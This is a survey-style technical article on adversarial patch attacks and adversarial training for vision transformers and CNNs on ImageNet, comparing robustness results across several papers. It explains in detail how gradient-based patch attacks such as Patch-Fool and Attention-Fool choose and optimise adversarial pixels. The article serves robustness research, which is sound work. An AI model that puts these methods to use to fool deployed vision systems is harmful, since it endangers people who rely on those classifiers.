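# Adversarial training against patch attacks in vision transformers and convolutional networks

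## Patch attacks, adversarial training and how robustness is measured

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the photo dataset used in most of this research. An adversarial attack changes a picture to make the classifier get it wrong. Much of the research on these attacks studies changes spread over the whole image that are too faint for a person to notice. A patch attack instead overwrites one small region with whatever pixels are most likely to cause an error. The usual defence against faint, image-wide changes is adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images.

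Most image classifiers are either convolutional networks (CNNs) or the newer vision transformers (ViTs). Several studies of normally trained models found that ViTs are more robust than CNNs to faint perturbations but less robust to patches. It is hard to tell whether adversarial training changes that order, because the usual form of adversarial training and the patch attack change images in very different ways, and because researchers measure robustness in more than one way.

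### How the two architectures read an image

ImageNet models usually take colour images of 224×224 pixels as input. With three colour values per pixel, each image is 150,528 numbers, each from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright).

A CNN slides small filters, often 3×3 pixels, over these numbers. At every position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it, using the same weights each time. A single layer therefore combines only close neighbours. The next layer applies its own filters to that output, so its values depend on a somewhat larger area, and it takes many layers before one value depends on most of the image. Most of the comparisons use the ResNet family of CNNs, where the number in a name like ResNet-50 is the number of layers.

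A ViT first splits an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² squares of side P (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*). A 224×224 image split into 16×16 squares gives N = 196, and each square holds 16×16×3 = 768 numbers. The network flattens each square's numbers into a list, uses a learned matrix to turn the list into a vector, and adds a learned vector that encodes the square's position. The sequence also includes an extra vector, the class token, from which the network reads the final answer.

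The self-attention layer then computes, for each square, a weight for every square in the sequence. The weights sum to 1, and the layer mixes information from all the squares in those proportions. A square in one corner can therefore affect a square in the opposite corner in the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point to this as the main contrast with CNNs, where every layer has locality built in. A ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. DeiT, the ViT family in most of the comparisons, relies on heavy data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) instead of extra pretraining data.

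The literature uses "patch" both for the squares into which a ViT divides an image and for the region an attacker alters. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a defence, uses the word both ways within a few paragraphs. Below, a *token* is one of the 196 fixed squares, whatever it contains, and an *adversarial patch* is a region that an attacker overwrites. The two can coincide, as they do in *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) and *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021). Both papers placed adversarial patches exactly on tokens, so that each patch filled one token, or about 0.5% of the image. A 16×16 sticker placed off the grid would overlap as many as four tokens.

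### What the attacker may change

A threat model states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the first two parts as a set S of allowed perturbations. The attacker picks a perturbation δ from S and adds it to the image x. In an ℓ∞ attack (read "ell-infinity") every value may change, each by at most ε:

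$$S_\infty = \{\delta : |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every } i\}$$

A common choice on ImageNet is ε = 4/255, four steps on the 0-to-255 scale on which computers store colour.

In a patch attack the limit falls on area. Let m be a mask that equals 1 inside a small region and 0 elsewhere, and let p hold any valid pixel values at all. The attacked image is

$$x' = (1 - m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

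where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Outside the region nothing changes. Inside it, the only limit is that a value must stay between 0 and 1.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a single sticker to work in any scene. They optimised it over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, then printed it and placed it on a table next to a banana. Adding the sticker changed the output of VGG16, a CNN, from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. Comparisons of architectures mostly use an easier attack, which computes a new patch for each image and counts any wrong label as a success. Gu and colleagues chose this attack because universal patches, and attacks made without access to the model, rarely succeed when they cover a single token.

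Access matters a great deal here. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute how the loss L (the number that training tries to make small) responds to each value in the image. The standard way to exploit this is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

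Here θ is the weights and y is the correct class. Each step moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns the result to the allowed set, which for an ℓ∞ attack means clipping each value to within ε of the original. The same loop can produce a patch attack if the attacker updates only the values inside the mask and clips them only to the valid range. Gu and colleagues ran 10,000 steps of size 2/255, and 128 steps of that size are enough to take a value from black to white.

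PGD finds a damaging perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 images, accuracy was 56.1% after a single gradient step, 50.0% after seven smaller PGD steps and 45.8% after twenty. Accuracy measured this way is an upper bound that a better attack may lower, so the reliability of a comparison between a ViT and a CNN depends on how strong the attack on each one is.

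### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the training images. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside the objective:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low (the outer minimum) even under the allowed perturbation with which the attacker can raise it most (the inner maximum).

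In each step of ℓ∞ adversarial training, the trainer takes a batch of images and moves each to a random point within ε of the original. PGD then runs for a few steps (seven in the CIFAR-10 experiments) with the weights fixed, producing an attacked copy of each image. The trainer computes the loss on these copies with their correct labels and updates the weights to reduce it. The attack on the next batch uses the updated weights. The justification is Danskin's theorem, which shows that the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, which are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues report that the procedure still lowers the adversarial loss steadily.

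Adversarial training with seven attack steps needs eight gradient computations per weight update, while ordinary training needs one, so some experimenters use fast adversarial training, which takes a single attack step per image. The formula doesn't require S to be an ℓ∞ set. If S is a set of patches, the result is patch adversarial training.

Adversarial training gives only partial protection, even against the attack it trains on. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), robust ImageNet models classify between 26% and 64% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at ε = 4/255. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which covers 36 models across vision transformers and convolutional networks, still calls adversarial training the most reliable defence.

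### Why ℓ∞ training promises nothing about patches

The table below compares the two budgets. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes. The patch column assumes that the attacker changes each value in one token by 0.5, which is always possible because any value between 0 and 1 can move that far in at least one direction without leaving the range.

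| | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 4/255 | One overwritten token |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | 150,528 | 768 |
| Change in each value | 0.016 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 norm | 6.1 | 13.9 |
| ℓ1 norm | 2,361 | 384 |

Each change inside the token is about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit, and the patch perturbation's ℓ2 norm is more than twice that of the ℓ∞ perturbation. Its ℓ1 norm, however, is smaller by a factor of six, so a patch attack is not simply a stronger ℓ∞ attack. The two sets share only the perturbations that stay inside one token and change no value by more than 4/255, and the largest ℓ2 norm among these is about 0.43.

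That overlap is the only part of the patch threat that ℓ∞ training addresses directly. In Mądry and colleagues' formulation, a small worst-case loss means that no allowed attack succeeds, and they state explicitly that this guarantee applies to perturbations in S. A network could therefore score perfectly on the ℓ∞ objective and still fail on every patch outside S.

Adversarial training against small changes to every pixel might even make a network more vulnerable to patches. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) shows how this can happen in a simple two-class problem. One strong feature usually matches the class, while many weak features each correlate only slightly with it but together predict it well. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is robust to a small shift in every feature, because no small shift can flip the strong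 one, but a single large change to that feature can cause an error. A classifier that adds up the weak features can withstand the single large change but not a tiny shift in all of them. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for an ℓ∞ attack and an ℓ1 attack of suitable sizes, no classifier can average less than 50% error over the two, which is no better than giving the same answer every time.

A patch is also a large change in one place, so the example gives a reason to worry. But it doesn't prove anything about real networks, because the theorem concerns ℓ1 attacks, not contiguous squares of pixels, and Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their data distribution is far simpler than real images.

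Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, trained face-recognition CNNs against ℓ∞ attacks and then attacked them through a pair of eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of the pixels. Against strong versions of the eyeglass attack, even the best of these networks stayed below 40% accuracy. The training did protect against ℓ∞ attacks, since one network trained in stages up to ε = 16/255 kept 83.8% accuracy under a 20-step ℓ∞ attack at 4/255. Wu and colleagues attribute the low accuracy under the eyeglass attack to the mismatch between the training and test attacks, which seems right. ℓ∞ training therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to patches, but it may still help. Experiments are needed to determine how much protection carries over to patches, and whether it carries over equally in ViTs and CNNs.

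### Accuracy, fooling rate and ranking

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The *fooling rate*, also called attack success rate, counts only images that the model got right to begin with, and gives the share of those that the attack turns into errors. If the same test images go into all three,

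robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − fooling rate).

Robust accuracy therefore reflects both how good the model is at the task and how well it withstands the attack, as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also notes.

This can reverse a comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models face the same 1,000 images.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
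| Correct on clean images | 800 | 600 |
| Turned into errors by the attack | 400 | 240 |
| Still correct | 400 | 360 |
| Robust accuracy | 40% | 36% |
| Fooling rate | 50% | 40% |

The same attack results give Model A the better robust accuracy and Model B the better fooling rate because the two metrics divide by different totals. Gu and colleagues use a third metric, the fooling rate over only the images that both models classify correctly. If Model B's 600 correctly classified images are all among Model A's 800, the two models share those 600. If the attack on Model A breaks all 200 of the images that only Model A classified correctly, plus 200 of the shared ones, Model A has the better fooling rate on the shared images, at 200/600, or 33%, against 40% for Model B.

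The best measure depends on its purpose. Someone deploying a classifier probably cares about robust accuracy, because it counts all errors, whatever their cause. Someone testing whether self-attention is a weak point is better served by a fooling rate on shared images, which removes most of the effect of differences in clean accuracy. The choice matters more with adversarial training, which tends to lower clean accuracy and may lower it more in one architecture than in the other. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to good practice, recommends reporting clean accuracy alongside every robustness result, partly because a defence that greatly reduces clean accuracy may be useless.

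A *robustness ranking* orders two comparable architectures by their robust accuracy under a stated attack. Gu and colleagues found that details such as the type of normalisation layer noticeably affect robustness, so they trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 with exactly the same recipe as DeiT-small and DeiT-tiny, ViTs of similar size. If the recipes differ, their effect on robustness can be mistaken for an effect of the architecture.

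The choice of attack matters just as much, because it can change how models rank. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) scored a large collection of models on two tests of adversarial robustness and found a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order on both. Fu and colleagues attacked normally trained models, confining the attack to one token and varying only how far each value could move. With a cap of 8/255, DeiT-small had 66.8% robust accuracy and ResNet-50 had 51.2%. At 128/255 the order reversed, with 14.5% for DeiT-small and 24.6% for ResNet-50. With no cap, the figures were 6.3% and 24.0%.

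## Patch attacks on normally trained models

Normally trained ViTs tolerate faint, image-wide changes better than CNNs of similar size. When Fu and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD with ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one level on the 0-to-255 colour scale, DeiT-small kept 53.7% robust accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 35.0%. This lead nearly disappears at ε = 0.005, where DeiT-small kept 2.9% and ResNet-50 kept 0.2%. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) reports 0% for both under AutoAttack at the more usual ε = 4/255.

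Under patch attacks, the order is usually reversed, and the CNN is more robust. But the order also depends on how strongly the attacker changes the pixels and how the experimenters trained the CNN, so it is less consistent than the headline results suggest.

### Overwriting whole tokens

Gu and colleagues provide the best-controlled comparison, using pairs of models with the same training recipe and similar clean accuracy. They paired DeiT-small (79.9%) with ResNet-50 (78.8%), and DeiT-tiny (72.2%) with ResNet-18 (69.4%). They overwrote one to four tokens and measured the fooling rate on images that both models in a pair had classified correctly.

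| Tokens attacked | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 30.6% | 63.3% | 39.4% |
| 2 | 95.4% | 59.3% | 95.8% | 73.8% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 77.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% |

Attacking one token fools DeiT-small twice as often as it fools ResNet-50. An attacker needs two tokens on ResNet-50 to do roughly as much damage as one does on DeiT-small. With four tokens, about 2% of the image, the attack fools both models on almost every image, so the difference between them is small.

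The attack also succeeded sooner on the ViTs. When it caused an error, it took an average of 65 steps on DeiT-tiny and 342 on ResNet-18, and 294 on DeiT-small and 455 on ResNet-50. It could run for 10,000 steps, so the ResNets' lower fooling rates are probably not due to the attack stopping too early. The ViTs were also fooled more often when the attack had to produce a specific wrong class, chosen at random for each image. In that setting, a one-token patch succeeded on 24.9% of images for DeiT-small and 7.4% for ResNet-50.

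A ViT can cope with damaged tokens, and its weakness is specific to pixels that someone has optimised against it. Gu and colleagues also applied severe natural corruptions, such as noise and blur, to randomly chosen tokens. With 96 of the 196 tokens corrupted, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of the images and ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2%. With all 196 corrupted, the figures were 38.9% and 49.8%.

All these patches align exactly with the ViT's token grid, which a real-world sticker would rarely do. When Gu and colleagues placed a patch of the same size at random, the fooling rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, though they report that the ViT remained the weaker model. ResNet-50 has no token grid, so its rate should stay near 30.6%. On that assumption, misalignment removes a bit less than half of the gap between the two models, so the aligned results overstate how much weaker a ViT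 would be against a physical patch.

The same experimenters trained several other architectures and attacked one token in each:

- Swin, a transformer that computes self-attention only inside local windows and shifts the windows between layers, was about as robust as the CNNs.
- LeViT, a hybrid of convolutional layers and self-attention, fell between the CNNs and the ViTs.
- Mixer, which cuts the image into tokens as a ViT does but has no self-attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4%, close to ResNet-50's.

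Mixer is the most informative of these because it shows that cutting an image into squares does not by itself produce the weakness. Global self-attention is therefore the most likely remaining explanation.

Swin's good result may not hold for other kinds of patch. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, trained a small generator network to produce a single patch that pushes any image towards a chosen class, wherever the patch is placed. At 48×48 pixels, or 4.6% of the image, the patch succeeded on 59.5% of images with Swin-B and 6.7% with ViT-B/16, a plain ViT. At 80×80 pixels, it succeeded on 99.6% and 97.1%. Swin was therefore less robust than the plain ViT, the reverse of the earlier result, but this attack used a much larger, reusable patch and a fixed target class. Shao attacked no CNN, so the results don't show how Swin compares with a ResNet.

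### How Patch-Fool works

Gu and colleagues used a generic gradient attack, while Fu and colleagues designed Patch-Fool to also exploit self-attention. The attack requires choosing which token to overwrite and what to put there.

To choose the token, the attack runs the clean image through the ViT and reads off the attention weights. Each layer contains several attention calculations that run in parallel, called heads. Let $a_j^{(l,h,i)}$ be the weight that token i gives to token j in head h of layer l. The importance of token j in that layer is the total weight it receives:

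$$s_j^{(l)} = \sum_{h,i} a_j^{(l,h,i)}$$

Patch-Fool overwrites the token with the highest score in layer 5, or the top few if it is allowed to attack more than one. Scores from any of the first six layers worked about equally well, leaving DeiT-base, the largest of the three DeiTs tested, with a robust accuracy between 21.0% and 24.0%. The attack was generally weaker with scores from later layers, and Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because each position by then contains information from many other tokens.

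To fill the chosen token p, the attack maximises a loss with two parts:

$$J = J_{CE} + \alpha \sum_{l}\sum_{h,i} a_p^{(l,h,i)}$$

$J_{CE}$ is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which rises as the model gives the correct class a lower probability. The other part is the attention that token p receives, summed over all layers. The coefficient α is 0.002.

These two aims can conflict, because a change that draws more attention to the token might also make the correct answer more likely. Patch-Fool handles this with a method called PCGrad. Let g be the gradient of the classification loss and $g_l$ the gradient of the attention term for layer l. If their inner product is negative, so that they pull in opposing directions, the attack replaces $g_l$ with

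$$g_l' = g_l - \frac{\langle g_l, g\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g$$

This removes the part of the attention gradient that works against misclassification. If the inner product is positive, $g_l$ stays as it is. The attack then moves the pixels along $g + \alpha\sum_l g_l'$ using Adam for 250 steps. The step size starts at 0.2 and shrinks by 5% every ten steps.

The attention term strengthened the attack only when the gradients were corrected. With one token attacked, DeiT-base kept 22.12% robust accuracy under the plain classification loss and 18.95% under the corrected two-part loss, about three percentage points lower. When Fu and colleagues added the two parts without correcting the gradients, DeiT-base kept 63.46%, so the attack was much weaker than with the classification loss alone.

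ResNets have no attention weights, so the attack uses the plain classification loss and ranks the same 16×16 squares by saliency, the average absolute gradient of their pixels.

### Is the comparison unfair to ViTs?

Fu and colleagues largely answered the objection that the ViTs face an attack designed for them while the CNNs face an ordinary one. They attacked every model using the plain classification loss and varied only the patch placement. The table shows robust accuracy on 2,500 ImageNet images with one token attacked.

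| Model | Random placement | Placement by saliency | Placement by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny | 5.21% | 6.49% | 4.01% |
| ResNet-18 | 20.43% | 12.66% | – |
| DeiT-small | 7.41% | 11.70% | 6.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57% | 24.00% | – |
| DeiT-base | 24.76% | 24.67% | 22.12% |
| ResNet-152 | 32.09% | 22.64% | – |

With the most effective placement for each model, DeiT-small keeps 6.25% accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 24.00%. The paper's text gives this gap as 16.31 points, but its table gives 17.75. With random placement, where both models face the same procedure, the gap grows to 24 points. It also grows in the other two model pairs. Choosing the location carefully helps the attacker more against a ResNet than against a ViT, so the ViTs compare more favorably under the tailored attack than under random placement.

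The result for the largest pair is much weaker. Under the attacker's best patch placement for each model, DeiT-base and ResNet-152 differ by 0.52 points, which is 13 images out of 2,500 and well within sampling error. If the attacker places the patch by saliency on both, DeiT-base is slightly more robust. Adding the attention loss produces a gap of 3.7 points. Attacking a second token without that loss produces a wider gap, with accuracy of 1.32% for DeiT-base and 7.41% for ResNet-152. The claim that ViTs are consistently weaker is therefore true of the final attack, but for large models with one attacked token it depends on a small difference.

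These figures also agree with the matched-recipe results on the size of the gap between the architectures, though not on the fooling rates themselves. Dividing by the clean accuracies that Fu and colleagues report gives a fooling rate, under random placement, of about 91% for DeiT-small and 59% for ResNet-50. Gu and colleagues found 61.5% and 30.6%. Their rates are about 30 points lower, but the gap is 32 points in one paper and 31 in the other. For the smallest pair, the gaps are 21 and 24 points. Some of that agreement may be luck, since the optimisers, the ResNet weights and the test images all differ. Still, if the gap came from a quirk of either attack, two experiments this different would be unlikely to produce such similar gaps.

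### Attention-Fool and the position of the patch

In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) argue that Patch-Fool targets the wrong quantity by trying to raise the final attention weights, where gradients are often too small to be useful. Their attack, Attention-Fool, raises the raw similarity scores from which the network computes those weights. A version of its loss that concentrates on the class token's attention to the patch gave more reliable results.

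The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images and 250 PGD steps, with the 16×16 patch always on the top-left token. An appendix repeats them with the patch in the centre. The table gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, both in percent. The suffix 384 marks models that take 384×384 images. "Momentum" means that each step also uses a running average of earlier gradients, and "attention" means that the attack adds the class-token loss.

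| Model | Clean | Corner, plain | Corner, momentum | Corner, momentum and attention | Centre, momentum | Centre, momentum and attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 55.1 | 49.0 | – | 31.1 | – |
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.2 | 1.9 | 11.1 | 2.6 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
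| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 | 20.9 | 11.7 |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 58.8 | 41.7 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 45.9 |

This is not a matched comparison. ResNet-50's clean accuracy is 80.6% here and 76.2% in the Patch-Fool experiments, so the two groups evidently used different weights.

With the patch in the corner, ResNet-50 keeps more accuracy under the plain attack than every transformer except DeiT-B-384. Adding momentum to the attack lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by another six points, DeiT-B's by 19 points, and DeiT-T's from 19.8% to 1.5%. Testing with only the plain attack would therefore underestimate the DeiTs' weakness far more than ResNet-50's.

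The attention loss helps the attack most on models that kept some accuracy under the momentum attack. It lowers ViT-B-384's accuracy from 13.2% to 1.9%, but lowers DeiT-B's only from 16.8% to 13.1% and hardly affects DeiT-B-384's. Lovisotto and colleagues also tried Patch-Fool's attention loss in their own attack, without its choice of location and with PGD instead of Adam. DeiT-B kept 52.9% accuracy, more than it did with no attention term. Fu and colleagues saw a similar failure when they added their two losses without the gradient correction.

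ResNet-50 drops from 49.0% to 31.1% when the patch moves to the centre, while most of the transformers barely change. DeiT-B-384 then beats ResNet-50, but a 16×16 patch covers only 0.17% of its larger input, compared with 0.5% of ResNet-50's. Among models with 224×224 inputs, ResNet-50 stays ahead with the patch in either position, and its lead over DeiT-B shrinks from 36 points to 19 when each model faces the strongest attack in the table.

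Gu and colleagues found the same pattern when they mapped the fooling rate across the image. The rate was nearly even on the DeiTs and highest near the centre on the ResNets. ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the middle, which might have explained the ResNet result, so they repeated the test on ResNets with photographs whose subject is in a corner. The centre remained the most effective place to attack. Testing a CNN only with a patch fixed in the corner therefore overstates its robustness to an attacker who can choose the location.

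Lovisotto and colleagues also tried Patch-RS, a random-search attack that uses neither gradients nor attention weights. ResNet-50 kept 70.8% accuracy, DeiT-B 57.3%, ViT-B 49.8% and DeiT-T 44.0%. This attack is much weaker and still placed the patch in the corner, but the CNN did better than all the 224×224 transformers even though the attack doesn't exploit how transformers work internally.

### Few pixels, or weak changes

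All of these attacks could change every pixel in a token. To test whether that matters, Fu and colleagues built Sparse Patch-Fool, which can change only k pixels. It learns a score for each pixel along with the perturbation, and at every step it applies the perturbation only to the k highest-scoring pixels.

When the attack could change 0.05% of the image's pixels, or about 25 pixels in one token, DeiT-small kept 69.0% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 57.0%. At 0.3%, or about 150 of the token's 256 pixels, ResNet-50 led by 30.7% to 26.8%, and at 0.4% its lead was ten points. The larger models switch order at a higher share, since DeiT-base still led ResNet-152 by 32.1% to 25.1% at 0.4%.

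Another experiment fixed the number of changed pixels at 0.5% of the image, about 250 pixels, and varied how many tokens could contain them. Robust accuracy was as follows.

| Tokens that may contain changed pixels | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.89% | 24.00% |
| 4 | 3.61% | 6.93% |
| 16 | 1.44% | 1.24% |
| 64 | 2.64% | 0.16% |
| All 196 | 3.57% | 0.16% |

In every row, the attacker can set the same number of pixels to any values. These pixels damage the ViT more than the CNN when they are all in one token, and the CNN more when they are scattered over the image, although both models' accuracy is then so close to zero that the absolute difference is small. The ViT's weakness relative to the CNN is to concentrated changes, which a limit on the total area an attacker may change does not account for.

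Attention-Fool gives some support for this. When Lovisotto and colleagues shrank the patch from 16×16 to 8×8 pixels, a quarter of a token, DeiT-B's robust accuracy rose from 13.1% to 65.3% and ViT-B's from 0.1% to 50.1%. They didn't test the smaller patch on ResNet-50, so the results don't show whether a ViT becomes more robust than the CNN when the attacker controls only part of a token.

Attack strength has a similar effect. Mild Patch-Fool, the capped attack that reversed the order of DeiT-small and ResNet-50 between 8/255 and 128/255, also reverses it when the cap is on the ℓ2 norm. At a norm of 0.5, DeiT-small leads by 67.2% to 49.8%. At 4, the two are nearly level, at 22.8% and 24.2%, and at 6, DeiT-small has fallen to 9.7% while ResNet-50 has 24.1%.

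Beyond a moderate strength, making the pixels in a single square patch more extreme barely lowers ResNet-50's accuracy, which is still 24.0% with no limit on the change, while DeiT-small's keeps falling, to 6.25%. ℓ∞ adversarial training at 4/255 covers only changes far below the strength at which DeiT-small falls behind ResNet-50, a range where the ViT already leads in these tests.

### Texture patches and the training recipe

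Bai and colleagues reached a different conclusion with a different kind of patch, finding the ViT far more robust to their attack than the CNN. Their Texture Patch Attack draws on a fixed dictionary of textures and optimises the pattern, instead of setting each pixel freely. It could place four patches covering up to 10% of the image. They trained the ViT DeiT-small and the CNN ResNet-50 for 100 epochs (passes through the training set), and both reached almost the same clean accuracy. Under the attack, DeiT-small kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%.

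They suspected the training recipe, because DeiT-small had been trained with three forms of data augmentation and ResNet-50 with none of them. RandAug distorts training images at random, MixUp blends pairs of images, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. To test this, they retrained ResNet-50 with different combinations of the three.

| Model and augmentation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under texture patches |
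|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50, RandAug | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50, MixUp | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix and RandAug | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| ResNet-50, all three | 76.4% | 48.6% |
| DeiT-small, all three | 76.8% | 47.7% |

CutMix alone closed ResNet-50's 28-point gap with DeiT-small without reducing clean accuracy, probably because training on images with foreign rectangles pasted in teaches a network to ignore them. When both architectures are trained with the same three augmentations, they are less than a point apart. Against ten patches, accuracy was 34.5% for the best ResNet-50 and about 29% for DeiT-small.

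Bai and colleagues conclude that transformers are no more robust than CNNs to patch attacks. Their data support this, but don't show that the two are equally robust to patches in general. DeiT-small withstood nearly half of their texture-patch attacks with up to 10% of the image covered, while the white-box attack of Gu and colleagues fooled the same architecture every time with 2% covered. Texture patches are evidently a much weaker attack. They may act more like the natural corruptions that ViTs handle well than like pixels optimised to exploit the network, though nobody has tested this directly.

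Had Bai and colleagues stopped after their first comparison, they would have reported a big advantage for self-attention that really came from data augmentation.

### A disagreement over patches capped at 8/255

The results agree on how the models rank under unrestricted patches, but not under faint patches, where each value inside the token may change by at most 8/255. With faint patches, Gu and colleagues found DeiT-tiny weaker than ResNet-18, while Fu and colleagues found it stronger. The table gives both results as fooling rates, with the second column calculated from reported robust and clean accuracy.

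| Model, one token at 8/255 | Gu and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny | 11.2% | 20.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 3.1% | 36.9% |
| DeiT-small | 4.1% | 16.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.9% | 32.8% |

(The text of the first paper gives 2.9% for ResNet-18, which makes no difference here.)

The order is still reversed after converting both papers' results to the same measure, so the papers don't disagree only because one reports fooling rates and the other robust accuracy. Restricting the second column to images that both models classify correctly would probably not change this, because DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18 have nearly equal clean accuracy but are 12 points apart under attack.

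The results differ most for the ResNets, whose fooling rates are more than eleven times higher in the second column, while the DeiTs' are two to four times higher. Any good explanation has to account for the larger gap in the ResNets.

Patch position could do it. Fu and colleagues placed the patch on a ResNet's most salient square, while Gu and colleagues appear to have averaged over positions. For a weak attack, saliency is close to the ideal guide. If each value $x_i$ in the square can change by at most ε, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that value, then for small changes the most the attacker can add to the loss is about

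$$\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

The square with the highest average absolute gradient maximises this sum. The patches on the DeiTs were placed by attention, which is less directly linked to the damage a small change can do. So at 8/255 the attack on the ResNets probably had the better placement, even though placement by attention works well on DeiTs when the patch is unrestricted. Running the capped attack on a DeiT with saliency placement would be an easy way to test this.

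The training recipe could also explain the difference in results. Fu and colleagues used the official ResNet weights, while Gu and colleagues retrained their ResNets with DeiT's recipe. Such a change can make a ResNet much more robust to texture patches, and here too the retrained ResNets are the robust ones. Smaller training choices can also matter. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with weight standardisation (a rescaling of the filter weights) had a patch fooling rate of 51.3%, and adding group normalisation raised it to 71.1% with almost the same clean accuracy.

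Neither explanation is complete. The DeiTs also have higher fooling rates in the second column, even though their recipes were similar in both papers, so the attacks themselves must differ in strength. My guess is that position and recipe both contribute, but separating their effects would require running both attacks on both sets of ResNet weights. Until that is done, the order at 8/255 is unsettled.

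### Differences among ViTs

ViTs also differ in their vulnerability to patches depending on how they were trained. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned four models that shared the basic ViT-B/16 design but had different pretraining to decide whether an image contains a person. They then optimised a patch with realistic fabric creases for each model and measured how often it made the model miss a person.

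| Pretraining | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Labelled images, ImageNet-21k (the larger set) | 40.0% |
| Labelled images, ImageNet-1k | 66.4% |
| DINOv3, a newer self-supervised method | 65.2% |
| DINO, a self-supervised method (no labels) | 99.97% |

A spread of 60 points within one architecture is about twice the gap between DeiT-small and ResNet-50 under a single overwritten token, but the two settings are very different. These patches covered 30% to 60% of the image and could simply have hidden the person. Cools and colleagues leave a comparison with random-noise patches to future work. Their success rate also counts people the model would have missed without a patch. There could be many such cases for DINOv3, which missed 31% of people in clean images in one set of results, although its clean accuracy is 81.0% there and 94.2% elsewhere in the paper. Cools and colleagues did not test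 any CNNs.

Cools and colleagues take the ImageNet-21k result as evidence that pretraining on more data makes a ViT more resilient. The Attention-Fool results suggest the opposite. ViT-B and DeiT-B share an architecture, but ViT usually relies on extra pretraining and DeiT on data augmentation. When the attack used momentum and placed the patch in the corner, ViT-B kept 3.1% accuracy and DeiT-B kept 16.8%. More pretraining data may help against large printed patches but not against a single optimised token, or another difference in training may explain the results. Predicting how a ViT will do under a patch attack therefore requires knowing how it was trained.

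## How a patch acts inside each architecture

In a ViT, an adversarial patch changes the information in its own token and can also change how much weight other tokens give to that information. In a CNN, it changes only the information, because training has already fixed the weights used to combine neighbouring positions.

### One changed token in self-attention

A self-attention layer multiplies each token's vector $x_i$ by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The score between tokens i and j compares i's query with j's key. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the output for token i is the weighted sum of the values:

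$$z_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{z_{im}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key.

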